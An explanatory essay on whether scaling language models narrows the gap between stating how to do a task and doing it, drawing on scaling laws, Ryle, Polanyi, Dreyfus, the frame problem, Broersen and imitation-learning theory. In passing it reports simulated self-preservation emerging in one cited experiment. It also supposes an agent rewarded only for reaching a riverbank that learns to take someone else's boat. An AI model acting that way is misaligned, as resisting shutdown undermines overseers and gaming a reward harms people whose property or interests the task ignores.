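# Does scaling language models close the gap between what they can say and what they can do?

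## What the question asks and what scaling means

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting it one small piece at a time. These models write essays, answer medical questions and produce computer code. Companies also connect them to software and machines so that their output can send an email, order stock for a shop or move a robot's arm. A model may correctly describe how to do a task but take the wrong step when it has to do that task in a particular situation. For several years, developers improved their models mainly by scaling, which means making them larger and training them on more text. Researchers disagree about whether scaling also closes the gap between explaining a task and doing it.

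### Training a language model

Training starts from a very large body of text, often trillions of tokens, a token being a word or a fragment of one. A neural network takes in a run of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program compares this prediction with the token that actually came next, then adjusts the network's internal numbers, its parameters, to make that token more probable. In the notation of *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, this stage, called pretraining, maximises

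L(U) = Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

where uᵢ is the token at position i, k is the number of earlier tokens in view, and Θ stands for the parameters. Nobody has to label the data, because the text supplies its own answers. It also supplies the next input. When the network guesses wrongly during pretraining, the program feeds it the true token anyway and moves on, so a wrong guess has no effect on what the network meets next. In use that protection disappears, and the model has to continue from its own output.

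Pretraining yields a model that continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as instructions paired with good responses. They then use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model acts, receives a reward, and is adjusted to get more of it. To base the reward on human preferences, developers have people compare pairs of answers, train a second model to imitate their choices, and use its scores as the reward. In mathematics and programming, the reward can instead come from an automatic checker, which gives +1 if the answer is right or the code compiles and −1 if not. Rewarding answers that people like is still rewarding text, and training bears directly on action only when the reward depends on what the output brought about.

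### From model to agent

Text alone changes nothing outside the conversation. To make a model act, developers wrap it in a harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. Van Duijn and colleagues write this as "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness". The agent works in a loop. The harness sends the model a goal and a list of tools, and the model outputs text that names a tool and its arguments. The harness then runs the tool, appends the result to the text so far, and calls the model again. The loop repeats until the model outputs a stop signal.

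Much can go wrong in that loop that never arises in an essay. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, say the model must pick the right subgoal, fill in the arguments correctly, recognise when an observation is incomplete or misleading, keep track of the relevant state, and stop for the right reason. A plausible plan satisfies none of these requirements by itself. Zhu and Cai also insist that a test always evaluates a configured system, S = (M, H, E, U), made up of the model, the harness, the environment, and the user or institution that delegates the task. Success then has to be judged from the environment, because an agent's own report that it has finished is just more text.

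### Two kinds of competence

The best-known framework for separating knowledge of a language from the ability to use it comes from cognitive science. In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023) distinguish formal linguistic competence, which is knowledge of a language's rules and statistical patterns, from functional linguistic competence, which is the ability to use language to accomplish things in the world. A speaker with formal competence uses "are" in "The keys to the old, wooden kitchen cabinet are on the table", even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. Functional competence draws on abilities that are not specific to language, and they concentrate on four: formal reasoning, knowledge of the world, keeping track of a changing situation, and social reasoning.

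The distinction between language and other kinds of thinking comes from studies of the human brain. Scans show a network of regions that responds when people read or hear sentences but not when they do arithmetic, follow logical arguments or read computer code. People with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all language, can sometimes still play chess and reason about cause and effect. Language models can also be good at language but worse at reasoning. Some handled the construction "the better the syntax, the better the semantics" correctly but had trouble inferring from it that if the syntax is better, so is the semantics.

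*The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) argues that the distinction needs more justification, and that separate brain mechanisms in adults do not show that language and thought develop separately in children. This objection somewhat weakens the inference from brains to machines. It weakens less the simpler claim that tests of grammar and tests of reasoning measure different things, which evidence from model training supports.

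Mahowald and colleagues judged that formal competence improves drastically with more training data while functional gains are "less consistent", and later studies of open models measured the difference. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) tested six sizes of Pythia, a family of research models. The largest, with 1.4 billion parameters, had an accuracy of 0.824 on a standard grammar test and 0.757 on a composite functional test of physical common sense, situation tracking and the detection of absurdities. Grammar accuracy rose early and levelled off, and the functional score trailed below it. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) followed a single model, OLMo 2, through its training. It passed 80% on grammar within 25 billion tokens but needed at least 300 billion before it stayed above chance on false-belief tests, which ask where a character will look for an object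 that someone moved in the character's absence. Its results on the false-belief items themselves got worse during training. These models are small by current standards, and slow progress on a skill doesn't mean a model will never acquire it, but the studies show that the same amount of training can improve two skills by very different amounts.

The models' command of symbols is no longer in doubt. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 using the company's model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the 17-million-line proof.

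That result also shows why the distinction between formal and functional competence cannot be used here unchanged. Mahowald and colleagues count formal reasoning, such as proving a theorem, as functional competence, but a proof is text that a checker can judge without reference to any situation. The question about scaling needs a distinction between stating and doing. *Verbal competence* is the ability to produce correct and appropriate text about a task, including definitions, explanations, plans and stated reasons. It covers all of formal competence and a good part of functional competence. *Competent action in context* means choosing and carrying out steps that achieve the goal in a particular situation, taking into account what is left unstated, such as that a person going to a car wash has to bring the car. The boundary is not perfectly sharp, since advice to a particular person is both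 text and a step taken in that person's situation. Such advice counts as action because it has to serve that person's goal.

### What counts as scaling

In the strict sense, scaling means increasing three quantities: the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D, and the training compute C, counted in arithmetic operations. They are tied together by the approximation C ≈ 6ND, because processing one token uses each parameter about six times. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula to more than 400 models in 2022, and van Duijn and colleagues reproduce it:

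L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting held-out text. The fitted values are E ≈ 1.69, A ≈ 406.4, B ≈ 410.7, α ≈ 0.34 and β ≈ 0.28. The two fractions shrink as the model and its data grow, but E stays fixed because even the best predictor can't fully predict text. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula gives a loss of about 1.94. Doubling both quantities takes four times the compute and lowers the loss to about 1.89.

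This regularity makes scaling attractive to developers, who can estimate the benefit of a training run before paying for it. But the formula predicts error on text, not whether an agent finishes a job, and lower error doesn't guarantee improvement even on every written task. In 2023, McKenzie and colleagues documented a counterexample in which models had to judge whether a bet had been worth taking. In all the worked examples in the prompt, bets with good odds won and bets with bad odds lost. When a good bet had lost or a bad one had won, models trained with less compute scored near chance, and those trained with more scored below it. The larger models had apparently learned more thoroughly from the examples to judge a bet by its outcome instead of its odds.

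Three other changes often travel under the name of scaling and need separate names.

- **Reinforcement learning** changes what the model learns from. Developers can apply more or less of it to a model of any size.
- **Longer reasoning at run time** leaves the parameters alone. The model writes out a chain of thought, the reasoning that precedes its answer or action, and the user pays for more of it. Used well, the extra computation can let a smaller model beat a larger one on hard reasoning problems.
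- **A better harness** changes neither the model nor the length of its reasoning. Zhu and Cai point to SWE-agent, a programming agent whose designers gave the model commands suited to searching, editing and testing code, and found that the choice of interface materially affected results.

Changes to reasoning or the harness can also be elicitation, which means bringing out an ability the model already had. If a one-line reminder in the prompt corrects a wrong action, the model had the ability but failed to use it. Commercial developers usually change size, training, reasoning and harness together, so the difference between one product and its successor is weak evidence about the effect of any one change.

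### A rising score and a closing gap

A model can get better at doing the right thing without narrowing the gap between what it says and what it does. In a made-up example, a small model states the right action in 80% of tasks and takes it in 40%, while a larger model states it in 95% and takes it in 55%. The gap is 40 percentage points for both models.

| | States the right thing | Does the right thing | Difference | Right words, wrong action |
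|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 80% | 40% | 40 points | 40–60% of tasks |
| Larger model | 95% | 55% | 40 points | 40–45% of tasks |

Both abilities have improved by 15 points, so the gap has not changed. Someone who plots only the second column of figures will correctly report steady progress in action, even though plotting the difference shows no progress in closing the gap.

The knowing-doing gap is how much less often a model acts on the right thing than states it, measured on the same tasks. The last column shows why the two scores should come from the same tasks. Overall percentages don't determine how often a model states the right thing but acts wrongly. The small model might do so in as few as 40% of tasks, if it never acts correctly without also stating the right thing, or in as many as 60%, if half its successful actions come with wrong statements. With the same overall percentages,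 this share could therefore fall from 60% in the small model to 40% in the larger one, or rise from 40% to 45%. Telling these cases apart requires recording both the statement and the action for each task.

A narrowing gap can also be misleading, because scores stop at 100%. Once a model states the right thing in 95% of tasks, its verbal score can rise by only five more points, so any larger gain in its action score must narrow the gap. If a third model scored 99% in what it says and 75% in what it does, the gap would be 24 points, and the improvement in action would be real. But the gap might have narrowed partly because the verbal test was too easy to measure further progress, and a harder test could widen it again. A model can also have no gap and still perform badly, for example if it is wrong half the time both in what it says and in what it does.

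### Three positions

One position is that scale closes the gap. On this view, text contains so much about how people act and what happens when they do that a good enough predictor of text must eventually learn what competent action requires. Mahowald and colleagues grant that a model trained only on language could in principle acquire much of functional competence. If the position is right, the gap should shrink toward zero as developers increase only parameters, data and compute and keep the training recipe fixed.

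A rival position is that only training on action closes the gap. On this view, describing a task and performing it are different skills, and a learner acquires the second by acting and being corrected by the results. Larger models would explain tasks better and perhaps perform them better, but the gap would persist if the training method stayed the same. Adding reinforcement learning in realistic environments would close it, even if the model stayed the same size. Mahowald and colleagues lend some support to this view too, since they judge next-word prediction alone insufficient and note that further training often improves functional skills.

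The third possibility is a structural limit, a shortfall caused by the architecture or the training objective that would persist at any scale. People who hold this view can accept that practice helps with the kinds of situation a model has practised. They predict that the gap will reappear in new kinds of situation and that closing it will take a different sort of system. One candidate would be a system with separate modules for language and reasoning, which Mahowald and colleagues favour, although they do not claim that models built on language cannot achieve functional competence.

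A flat gap across model sizes would count against the first position but would not decide between the other two. Deciding between them requires training a model on action and then testing it on situations unlike those in its training. A falling gap is hard to interpret because the structural position allows the gap to shrink, as long as it levels off above zero, much as the loss levels off at E. Over a handful of model sizes, a gap that will level off can look the same as one that will reach zero.

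## Philosophical arguments about what competent action requires

If scores from a handful of model sizes cannot show whether the gap will close, an argument about what competent action requires might do better. Philosophers and early AI researchers made several such arguments, most long before large language models existed. They were writing about human intelligence or about programs that followed written rules, so their arguments need to be restated somewhat before they apply to a network trained on text.

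### Ryle: knowing how and knowing that

In *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945), the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle drew what became philosophers' standard distinction between knowing how to do something and knowing that something is true. He was attacking the "intellectualist" view that people act intelligently only because they first consider some truth about how to act. He imagined a clever chess player who teaches a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim. The opponent memorises them all and recites them on demand, but still plays badly. He may not think of the right maxim when he needs it, or may not see how it applies to the position on the board. Another maxim about when to use the others wouldn't help, because he would have to apply that one too.

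Ryle turned the example into a regress argument:

1. Suppose an act is intelligent only if the agent first considers, intelligently, a truth about how to perform it.
2. Considering a truth is itself an act, which an agent can perform well or badly.
3. To perform it well, the agent must first consider another truth intelligently, and before that another, without end.
4. Nobody could then ever begin an intelligent act.
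5. People do act intelligently, so the supposition is false.

Ryle made a similar regress argument about the step from accepting a maxim to acting on it. He admitted to filling and lighting his pipe while persuading himself to smoke less. Adding more persuasion would not explain how persuasion turns into action.

Ryle concluded that know-how "cannot be built up by accumulation of pieces of knowledge-that", so if pretraining only added facts, no amount of scaling would close the gap. But pretraining is a long course of exercises with corrections, which is close to how Ryle thought people acquire skills. The exercise is continuing text, which gives a language model far more practice at advising than at acting. Ryle regarded stating things as one more skill, and he pointed out that a man might give good advice without knowing how to behave, or the reverse. On his account, skill should follow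 practice, which fits the view that training on action closes the gap, though it doesn't rule out that practice at one skill carries over to another.

Ryle also thought that people can have a fact without being able to use it. His example was someone who can recite the distance from Oxford to Henley but, when told how far Nettlebed is from Henley, cannot work out the distance from Oxford to Nettlebed. He called this "museum-possession" of knowledge, as opposed to "workshop-possession". Some apparent failures to act on knowledge may therefore be failures to have it in usable form, and testing only whether a model can recite a fact will not distinguish the two.

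### Stanley and Williamson's reply

In 2001 the philosophers Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson defended the view that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. Much of their case is about grammar, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets it out in roughly these steps:

1. "Mary knows how to play the piano" has the same form as "Mary knows where to find an Italian newspaper".
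2. Knowing where to find a newspaper means knowing a fact that answers the question "where?"
3. So knowing how to play the piano means knowing a fact that answers the question "how?"

The fact in question is that a particular way of playing is a way Mary herself could play. An obvious objection is that a beginner could learn this fact when someone points to a pianist and says "that is a way you could play", and still be unable to play a note. Stanley and Williamson answer that Mary must also grasp the fact under a "practical mode of presentation", which roughly means thinking of that way of playing in a form that can guide her own hands. They answer the regress argument by denying that people must consider a truth before using it. Someone who turns a doorknob uses the knowledge that turning it opens the door, usually without thinking about it.

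The argument from grammar looks weaker outside English. Russian has a separate verb for knowing how, *umet'*, which takes an infinitive and never a question. Julia Tanney, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, doubts that ordinary usage can decide the matter. She says that her dog knows how to sit on command and knows that it should, and that the two phrases describe the same thing in that context. She also thinks the reply to the regress only moves the difficulty, because even if grasping a truth is an inner state, the truth must still be grasped properly and at the right time.

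The dispute matters less for scaling than one might expect, because neither side thinks the reciting chess player knows how to play. If Stanley and Williamson are right, stating and doing draw on the same kind of knowledge, so a text-trained model does not have to get from one kind to another. But it would still need the practical mode of presentation, which the encyclopedia links to practical capacities that take time and practice to master. It is disputed whether predicting text builds those capacities.

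### Polanyi: skill that people cannot put into words

The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that people know more than they can tell. A person can pick out a familiar face among thousands without being able to say how. In an earlier book, Polanyi discussed cyclists, who keep their balance by steering into a fall along a curve that depends on their speed and tilt. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and learning it does little to help a beginner.

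Applied to language models, the argument is that skilled people rely on knowledge they cannot put into words, while a model learns only from words. Its training would therefore leave out part of what skilled action needs, however much text developers add. Scaling should then leave a gap between what models can say and what they can do, and a wide one in skills that rely heavily on such knowledge.

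The conclusion does not quite follow, because writing reflects knowledge that the writer never states. Few English speakers could give the rule that makes "big red ball" sound right and "red big ball" wrong, yet they follow it, and a model can learn it from their sentences. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) argues that models can acquire tacit knowledge in a sense defined by the philosopher Martin Davies in 1990, which concerns the internal structure that causes a system's behaviour. This is a weaker notion than Polanyi's, whose examples involve perception and a body. Polanyi's argument still supports the narrower and more useful prediction that scale should help most where the skilled performance is itself text, as in writing or programming, and least where text only describes the performance, as with riding a bicycle.

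### Relevance and the missing oars

Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher, spent decades arguing that AI researchers had the wrong picture of skill. With his brother Stuart he described how a learner driver changes gear at set speeds because an instructor said so, while an experienced driver just responds to the car and the road. Dreyfus called this skilled coping. As *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026) puts his view, the mind does not "count out" alternatives but "zeros in" on what is relevant. His argument against rule-based AI runs as follows:

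1. Which facts and rules matter depends on the situation.
2. A program that has only explicit facts and rules needs further rules to decide which ones matter.
3. Those further rules also hold only in some situations, so the program needs rules for applying them, and so on.
4. People avoid the regress because their bodies, needs and past practice make certain things stand out.
5. A program built from explicit rules has nothing of the kind, so it will fail outside the situations its designers foresaw.

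This argument has the same structure as Ryle's regress, but it concerns relevance instead of intelligence. If a program must sort through its facts before it can act, enlarging it makes the problem worse because it has more facts to sort through.

AI researchers had already encountered a technical version of this difficulty. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem, which arose when they tried to make programs reason about action in formal logic. The programmer had to state what each action changes and everything it leaves unchanged, for example that moving a block does not alter its colour. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, this could take up to 100,000 statements, nearly all of them about properties that an action does not change.

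The closely related qualification problem is that an action succeeds only if its conditions hold, and no finite list covers them all. McCarthy's example is crossing a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present, unbroken and the right fit for each other, but anyone can keep adding conditions, such as that the hull has no hole and that nobody has chained the boat to the bank. An agent that tried to check every condition would never act, so any agent that does act must rely on a partial list, and it will sooner or later fail because of a condition it didn't check.

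McCarthy proposed a form of logic in which the program assumes that things are normal unless it has information to the contrary, and later logicians found compact ways of stating what an action leaves unchanged. These methods greatly shortened the list of facts a programmer had to write out, but they gave a program no way to decide which departures from normal are worth noticing. The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated this problem with a story about a robot that must rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it. The robot pulls out the wagon that holds the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. A second robot is designed to work out the consequences of its actions, and the bomb explodes while it is still proving that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. A third, designed to ignore irrelevant consequences, is destroyed while it is still listing the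 things it should ignore.

*Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) turned the frame problem into written prompts for current models. The prompts fairly test whether a model can pick out relevant facts when asked to, but an agent on the riverbank has to notice that the oars are missing when nobody has mentioned them.

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle describes practical wisdom as the ability to see what a particular case demands. Someone who knows that light meats are healthy, but not which meats are light, is less likely to produce health than someone who knows only that chicken is healthy. Aristotle argues that good action depends on particulars that general rules do not settle, so it requires a kind of perception that comes with experience. That is why, he thought, the young can be good at mathematics but not practically wise. On this view,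 a model's competence depends on its experience of cases, not on how much general knowledge it gains with scale. Text describes an enormous number of cases at second hand, but Aristotle's argument leaves open whether reading about them helps and whether it is enough.

In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec noted a similar contrast in machines. It was fairly easy to make computers play board games or do well on intelligence tests, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. Moravec's paradox is an observation, not an argument from premises that could be disputed. He explained it by the much longer time evolution has had to work on perception and movement. The paradox is a good reason not to assume that a system that can prove the Riemann hypothesis can also run an ordinary errand. By itself, it doesn't show how either ability will change with scale.

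### Trained networks do not follow rules

Dreyfus's argument against rule-based programs does not transfer directly to language models. Nearly all of these models are transformers, neural networks that handle context mainly through a mechanism called attention. For each token (a word or part of a word), the network computes how much weight to give each token in view, and tokens with larger weights have more influence on the prediction. Programmers don't write rules about which words matter, because the tokens' weights depend on parameters that are adjusted during training. This avoids the regress in which each rule needs a further rule for when to apply it.

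*The Metaphysics We Train* grants this and argues that transformers fail in a different way, because they reduce relevance to a calculation instead of "*caring*" about it. That may be true, but it is hard to derive a prediction from it. If the calculation picks out the missing oars as reliably as a worried rower would, the agent will act just as well. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026), which also connects Dreyfus with the frame problem, distinguishes high task performance from consciousness. That distinction is useful here because the question about scaling concerns performance.

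*Machines of Meaning* (2024) presents a stronger version of this argument, called the "prediction frame problem". Its premise is that a trained model is limited to its original training data and cannot keep learning incrementally as the world changes. If so, training on more data would cover more situations, but never those that arise afterwards. A harness reduces this problem considerably because it can put new facts into the model's input, and the model can use them without any change to its parameters. How well this works in truly unfamiliar situations is an empirical question.

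In the 1992 edition of his book against AI, Dreyfus accepted that neural networks work without explicit rules, but he raised a different worry. A network must generalise from the cases it has met, and it acts sensibly only if it treats cases as similar when people would. People's sense of similarity depends on their bodies and needs, so a network without these may generalise in ways that make no sense to us. This is the part of Dreyfus's case that applies to current models, and unlike the regress argument, it allows for partial success. A network might acquire much of the human sense of similarity from human text and still make mistakes in unusual cases.

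Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, draw a much stronger conclusion from the same philosophical tradition. They argue that hallucination, the confident production of falsehoods, follows from the transformer architecture, and that scaffolding around the model can mask it but never remove it. In their experiment with twelve models, simulated "self-preservation" emerged under long prompts. This documents a kind of failure, but results from twelve models cannot establish that every larger transformer must share it.

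### Broersen's disconnect

Broersen (2025), in *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*, gives an argument for a structural limit that is about language models from the start. Jan Broersen begins with a hierarchy of eight things a chatbot does with text, running from local patterns to global ones:

1. spelling and grammar
2. making conceptual sense
3. idiom and style
4. telling the truth
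5. being logical
6. being rational
7. being social
8. being ethical

"The flower smells purple" is grammatical but makes no conceptual sense. "Tree leaves are most often orange" makes sense but is false. A text that asserts something on its first page and denies it on its last breaks a logical pattern, and a learner can detect the contradiction only by taking in the whole text. Broersen accepts that a network can in principle learn all eight levels of pattern, since all are patterns in tokens, but the higher levels are harder because they depend on the lower ones.

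He also uses the word "knowledge" loosely, counting what a chatbot tells us as its knowledge in the same practical sense in which a book contains knowledge. He doesn't require the chatbot to have justified beliefs, and suspects that it has no beliefs at all. He asks whether its other behaviour depends on that knowledge. His standard comes from older AI programs called knowledge-based systems, which choose their actions by consulting stored facts, so that different facts would have led to different actions.

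Chess is again the main example. A chatbot can recite the rules perfectly, including the obscure ones, and then play a decent game until it suddenly makes an illegal move. Broersen attributes this to the chatbot having learned the rules from texts about rules and the moves from records of games, with nothing to connect the two. He also got a chatbot to agree that it ought to comply with users' special requests, and then asked it to stop responding, which it could not do. This example is weaker, as he partly concedes, because the software around a chatbot calls the model after every message, whatever the model has agreed to.

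His main argument does not depend on such slips:

1. Behaviour is based on knowledge only if some mechanism makes the behaviour depend on the knowledge.
2. Token prediction would work just as well on texts that preach one thing and practise another.
3. So token prediction does not supply such a mechanism.
4. More data and more training change the patterns a model learns, but the technique remains token prediction.
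5. So the disconnect remains at any scale.

The second step rests on a thought experiment about a library of chess books that all state the rules wrongly but print games that follow the real rules. A human reader would notice the contradiction at once. A model trained on these books would learn both patterns, so it would play legal chess and recite false rules, and nothing in its training would signal a conflict. Broersen thinks that ordinary models' statements match their behavior as often as they do because ordinary authors' statements match their own behavior. These authors are a common cause of what the model says and how it behaves, so a correlation between the two does not show that one causes the other.

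He therefore predicts that as models grow, the correlation will get stronger and the disconnect will become harder to see, though it will stay more visible in social and ethical behaviour than in grammar. On ordinary tests, this would look the same as a gap that scale is closing. The two views lead to different predictions only where the training text lacks the usual link between what people say and what they do.

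Broersen expects little from the usual remedies. Selecting better training texts hides the disconnect. He thinks using human ratings as a reward makes it worse, because the model receives the scores but not any good moral reasons the raters may have had for them, so its ethical behaviour and its ethical knowledge come from different sources. Instructions in the prompt work only to the extent that the model has already learned patterns of obedience.

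Broersen answers three objections. The first is that chatbots are lying and act on what they really believe. He replies that lying requires a belief, and that a model trained on text cannot tell an author's lie from an author's mistake. The second is that we misread chatbots, whose words might mean something that fits their behaviour. But their behaviour consists of those same words, he argues, so reinterpreting what they say would also reinterpret what they do. The third is that people also fail to do what they know they should. Broersen answers that a person shown the contradiction will make excuses, reflect, and revise either the belief or the conduct, while a chatbot apologises because developers trained it to and then repeats the mistake. He admits that this will not persuade anyone who cares only about behaviour and sees it improving with each new model.

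The thought experiment shows only that token prediction does not guarantee a connection between knowledge and behaviour, which is less than Broersen wants to establish. A network trained on ordinary text, where the two nearly always agree, might still form that connection. For example, using one internal representation of the rules of chess might well be the easiest way to predict both statements of the rules and records of games.

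There is some evidence that language models' words and choices share structure. *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports training models purely on choices typical of depression, such as withdrawal and inaction. The models' language also shifted towards consistently negative talk about themselves. If words and choices were as independent as Broersen supposes, this training should not have changed the language. But this is an effect of choices on words, and Broersen's claim is about the reverse.

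He equates a chatbot's knowledge with what it says, which is also open to doubt. *Inside-Out* (2025) found cases where a model failed to produce a correct answer in 1,000 attempts but ranked it above every incorrect candidate. A model can therefore hold information that its statements do not reveal, and that information might guide its behaviour.

A simpler difficulty for Broersen's argument is that a model's output becomes part of its input. If a model writes out the rule for castling before it chooses a move, it can use the written rule when it computes the move. Broersen concedes in a footnote that behaviour can be based on knowledge supplied in a prompt, and a chain of thought works in much the same way. He would say that the model responds to the rule only through patterns it has learned. But on Ryle's account people are in the same position, since applying a rule is a skill that no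 further rule can replace. Ryle's good chess player follows the rules and sound tactics without having them in mind. If Ryle is right, Broersen is holding chatbots to a standard that skilled people do not meet either, and the difference that matters is whether the system corrects itself, which Broersen raises in his answer about human failings.

### Agents that learn from results

Broersen's paper is about chatbots whose only behaviour is text on a screen. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) had already urged readers to consider the bare model separately from the system around it, and an agent is a very different system from a chatbot. Van Duijn and colleagues count an agent's actions as behaviour that researchers can study alongside its words. An agent playing chess through a program receives an error message when it tries an illegal move and can try again. If developers also train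 it by reinforcement learning on the results, illegal moves reduce its reward and become rarer. Broersen assumes in the fourth step that further training is always more token prediction, which is false for agents trained this way.

Part of his argument still holds. A reward for winning games reinforces good moves whether or not the agent can explain them. His complaint about human ratings applies here too, because the behaviour comes from the reward and the explanations come largely from text. Such training can narrow the knowing-doing gap by improving the actions without making stated knowledge guide them. It could even produce an agent that plays well and explains its play badly.

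Ryle's argument, if anything, favours this kind of training, provided that it teaches rather than drills. He contrasted the drill by which a seal learns tricks with the teaching that makes a recruit able to read maps. The recruit learns to judge his own performance, and can find and correct mistakes that no instructor pointed out. Reinforcement learning might produce either result, and a good score on the training tasks does not show which. Dreyfus's worry about generalisation leads to the same conclusion, since an agent that has practised in a thousand simulated shops may still see the wrong similarities in a real one. Polanyi's argument is weaker wherever an agent can practise, because it can learn from the results of its actions what nobody wrote down.

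Of these arguments, the qualification problem holds up best. Nobody can list every condition for crossing the river, and for the same reason nobody can write a reward that checks them all. An agent rewarded only for reaching the far bank may learn to take someone else's boat. More varied practice would teach it more of the unlisted conditions, and a larger model might also learn more of them from text. The argument gives no reason to think either would cover them all, but people overlook conditions too, so an agent that misses some need not be less competent than a person.

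## Learning theory: can training on text produce competent action?

Learning theory, the mathematical study of what a learner can acquire from data, gives estimates of how often an agent trained on text will make mistakes and how quickly scale would make them rarer. Philosophers' arguments give no such estimates, but getting them from learning theory requires simplifying both the learner and the world.

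### Why an imitator's mistakes pile up

The relevant branch of the theory concerns imitation. A learner trains on records of what an expert did in various situations, learns to predict the expert's next action, and then does whatever it predicts. Pretraining fits this description, with human writers as the experts and tokens as the actions.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, start from a bound that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. Suppose that, in the situations the expert gets into, the learner chooses a different action with probability ε. If each step costs between 0 and 1, then over T steps

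J(π) ≤ J(π*) + εT²

where J is the expected total cost, π is the learner's way of acting and π* is the expert's.

The square arises because one mistake can lead to more. A learner that copies a careful driver may steer slightly wrong and drift towards the verge. The careful driver never drifted, so the records hold no example of how to steer back, and in the worst case the learner gets every remaining step wrong. A first mistake at step t can therefore result in up to T − t + 1 mistakes, including the first. If the chance of a first mistake is about ε at each step, the expected total is up to roughly εT²/2. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the learner would average 0.1 mistakes if they were isolated, but could average about five if each led to more. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction problem that Kääriäinen devised in 2006, whose formula gives about 4.7 mistakes for these values. The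 learner in that problem trains as a language model does, always with the correct previous output as its input.

The bound improves if the expert corrects the learner in the situations that the learner itself reaches. Let ε now be the error rate in those situations, and let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uεT

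The proof replaces the learner with the expert one step at a time, and each of the T replacements changes the expected cost by at most uε. If a good driver could bring the car back within a second or two, u is small and the cost grows only in proportion to T. If the first mistake sends the car over a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic in T again, even with correction.

Ross and colleagues turned this into a training method called DAgger. The learner acts, the expert says what to do in each situation the learner reached, and the learner is trained again with those answers added to the records. DAgger beat earlier methods at steering in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros. Pretraining has no such step, since the text is already written and nobody corrects what the model itself writes.

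The quadratic bound is less discouraging than it looks, because its ε is the average error on a single step. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) instead bounded how far the learner's behaviour departs from the expert's over a whole sequence. They assumed that the learner trains with the logarithmic loss, as language models do, and that some model it could learn behaves exactly like the expert. Under these conditions, the gap between the expert's reward and the learner's, as a share of the total reward available, shrinks with more demonstrations and does not depend on the length of the task. In their experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the imitator worse. The results for generating language were similar, though less clear-cut.

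A finite network trained on the text of the internet probably does not meet the second condition. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) showed in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that when no available model fits, next-token prediction can produce one whose error exceeds the best available model's by a factor proportional to sequence length.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning*, give a small example in which one adjustable number governs a model's behaviour in two contexts. In the common context the tokens are coin flips, and the right setting is 0. In a rare context every token is a 1, and the best setting is 1. With a setting of 0, the model would get nearly everything right. But the loss adds up the error on every token of the rare sequences, so training sets the number to 1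 and spoils the common case, even with unlimited data. For a simple class of models, the researchers found a practical method that reduces the error amplification factor to about the square root of the sequence length. They also proved that no practical method that must pick a model from that class can do better in general, unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false.

These results give a good reason to expect scale to help. A larger network can represent more of what the experts do, so the best available model has less error for training to multiply. The theory leaves open how much larger the network would have to be.

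### When a model takes its own actions as evidence

Foster and colleagues also assume that the learner sees all the information the expert acted on. Text often violates this assumption, because writers know things they do not write down. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, illustrate the problem with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which box holds the prize always opens that one. A model trains on records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records omit what the expert knew.

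The model predicts perfectly when the expert chooses, because the expert always opens the box with the prize. When the model has to choose for itself, it picks a box at random, since the expert opened each equally often. It then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, as it would be if the expert had chosen. The true chance is one half, because the model's own choice carries no information about where the prize is. If θ is the position of the prize and a is the choice of box, the model computes P(θ | a) when it should compute P(θ | do(a)), which equals P(θ). In this notation from causal inference, "do" marks a choice that the agent made itself.

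The error can compound over many steps. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines, one of which paid out more often than the rest, and an imitator with a model of an expert who usually played the best machine. When the imitator treated its own past choices as evidence of which machine was best, it tended to repeat them, and in two of three runs it settled on a bad machine. It found the best machine in all three runs when it treated those choices as its own actions and learned only from the payouts.

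*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of this problem in language models. A model that can't identify the author of a research paper outputs a guess, "Maxwell". Once that name is in the text, the model continues as if Maxwell were the author, because people who named an author in its training text usually knew who it was.

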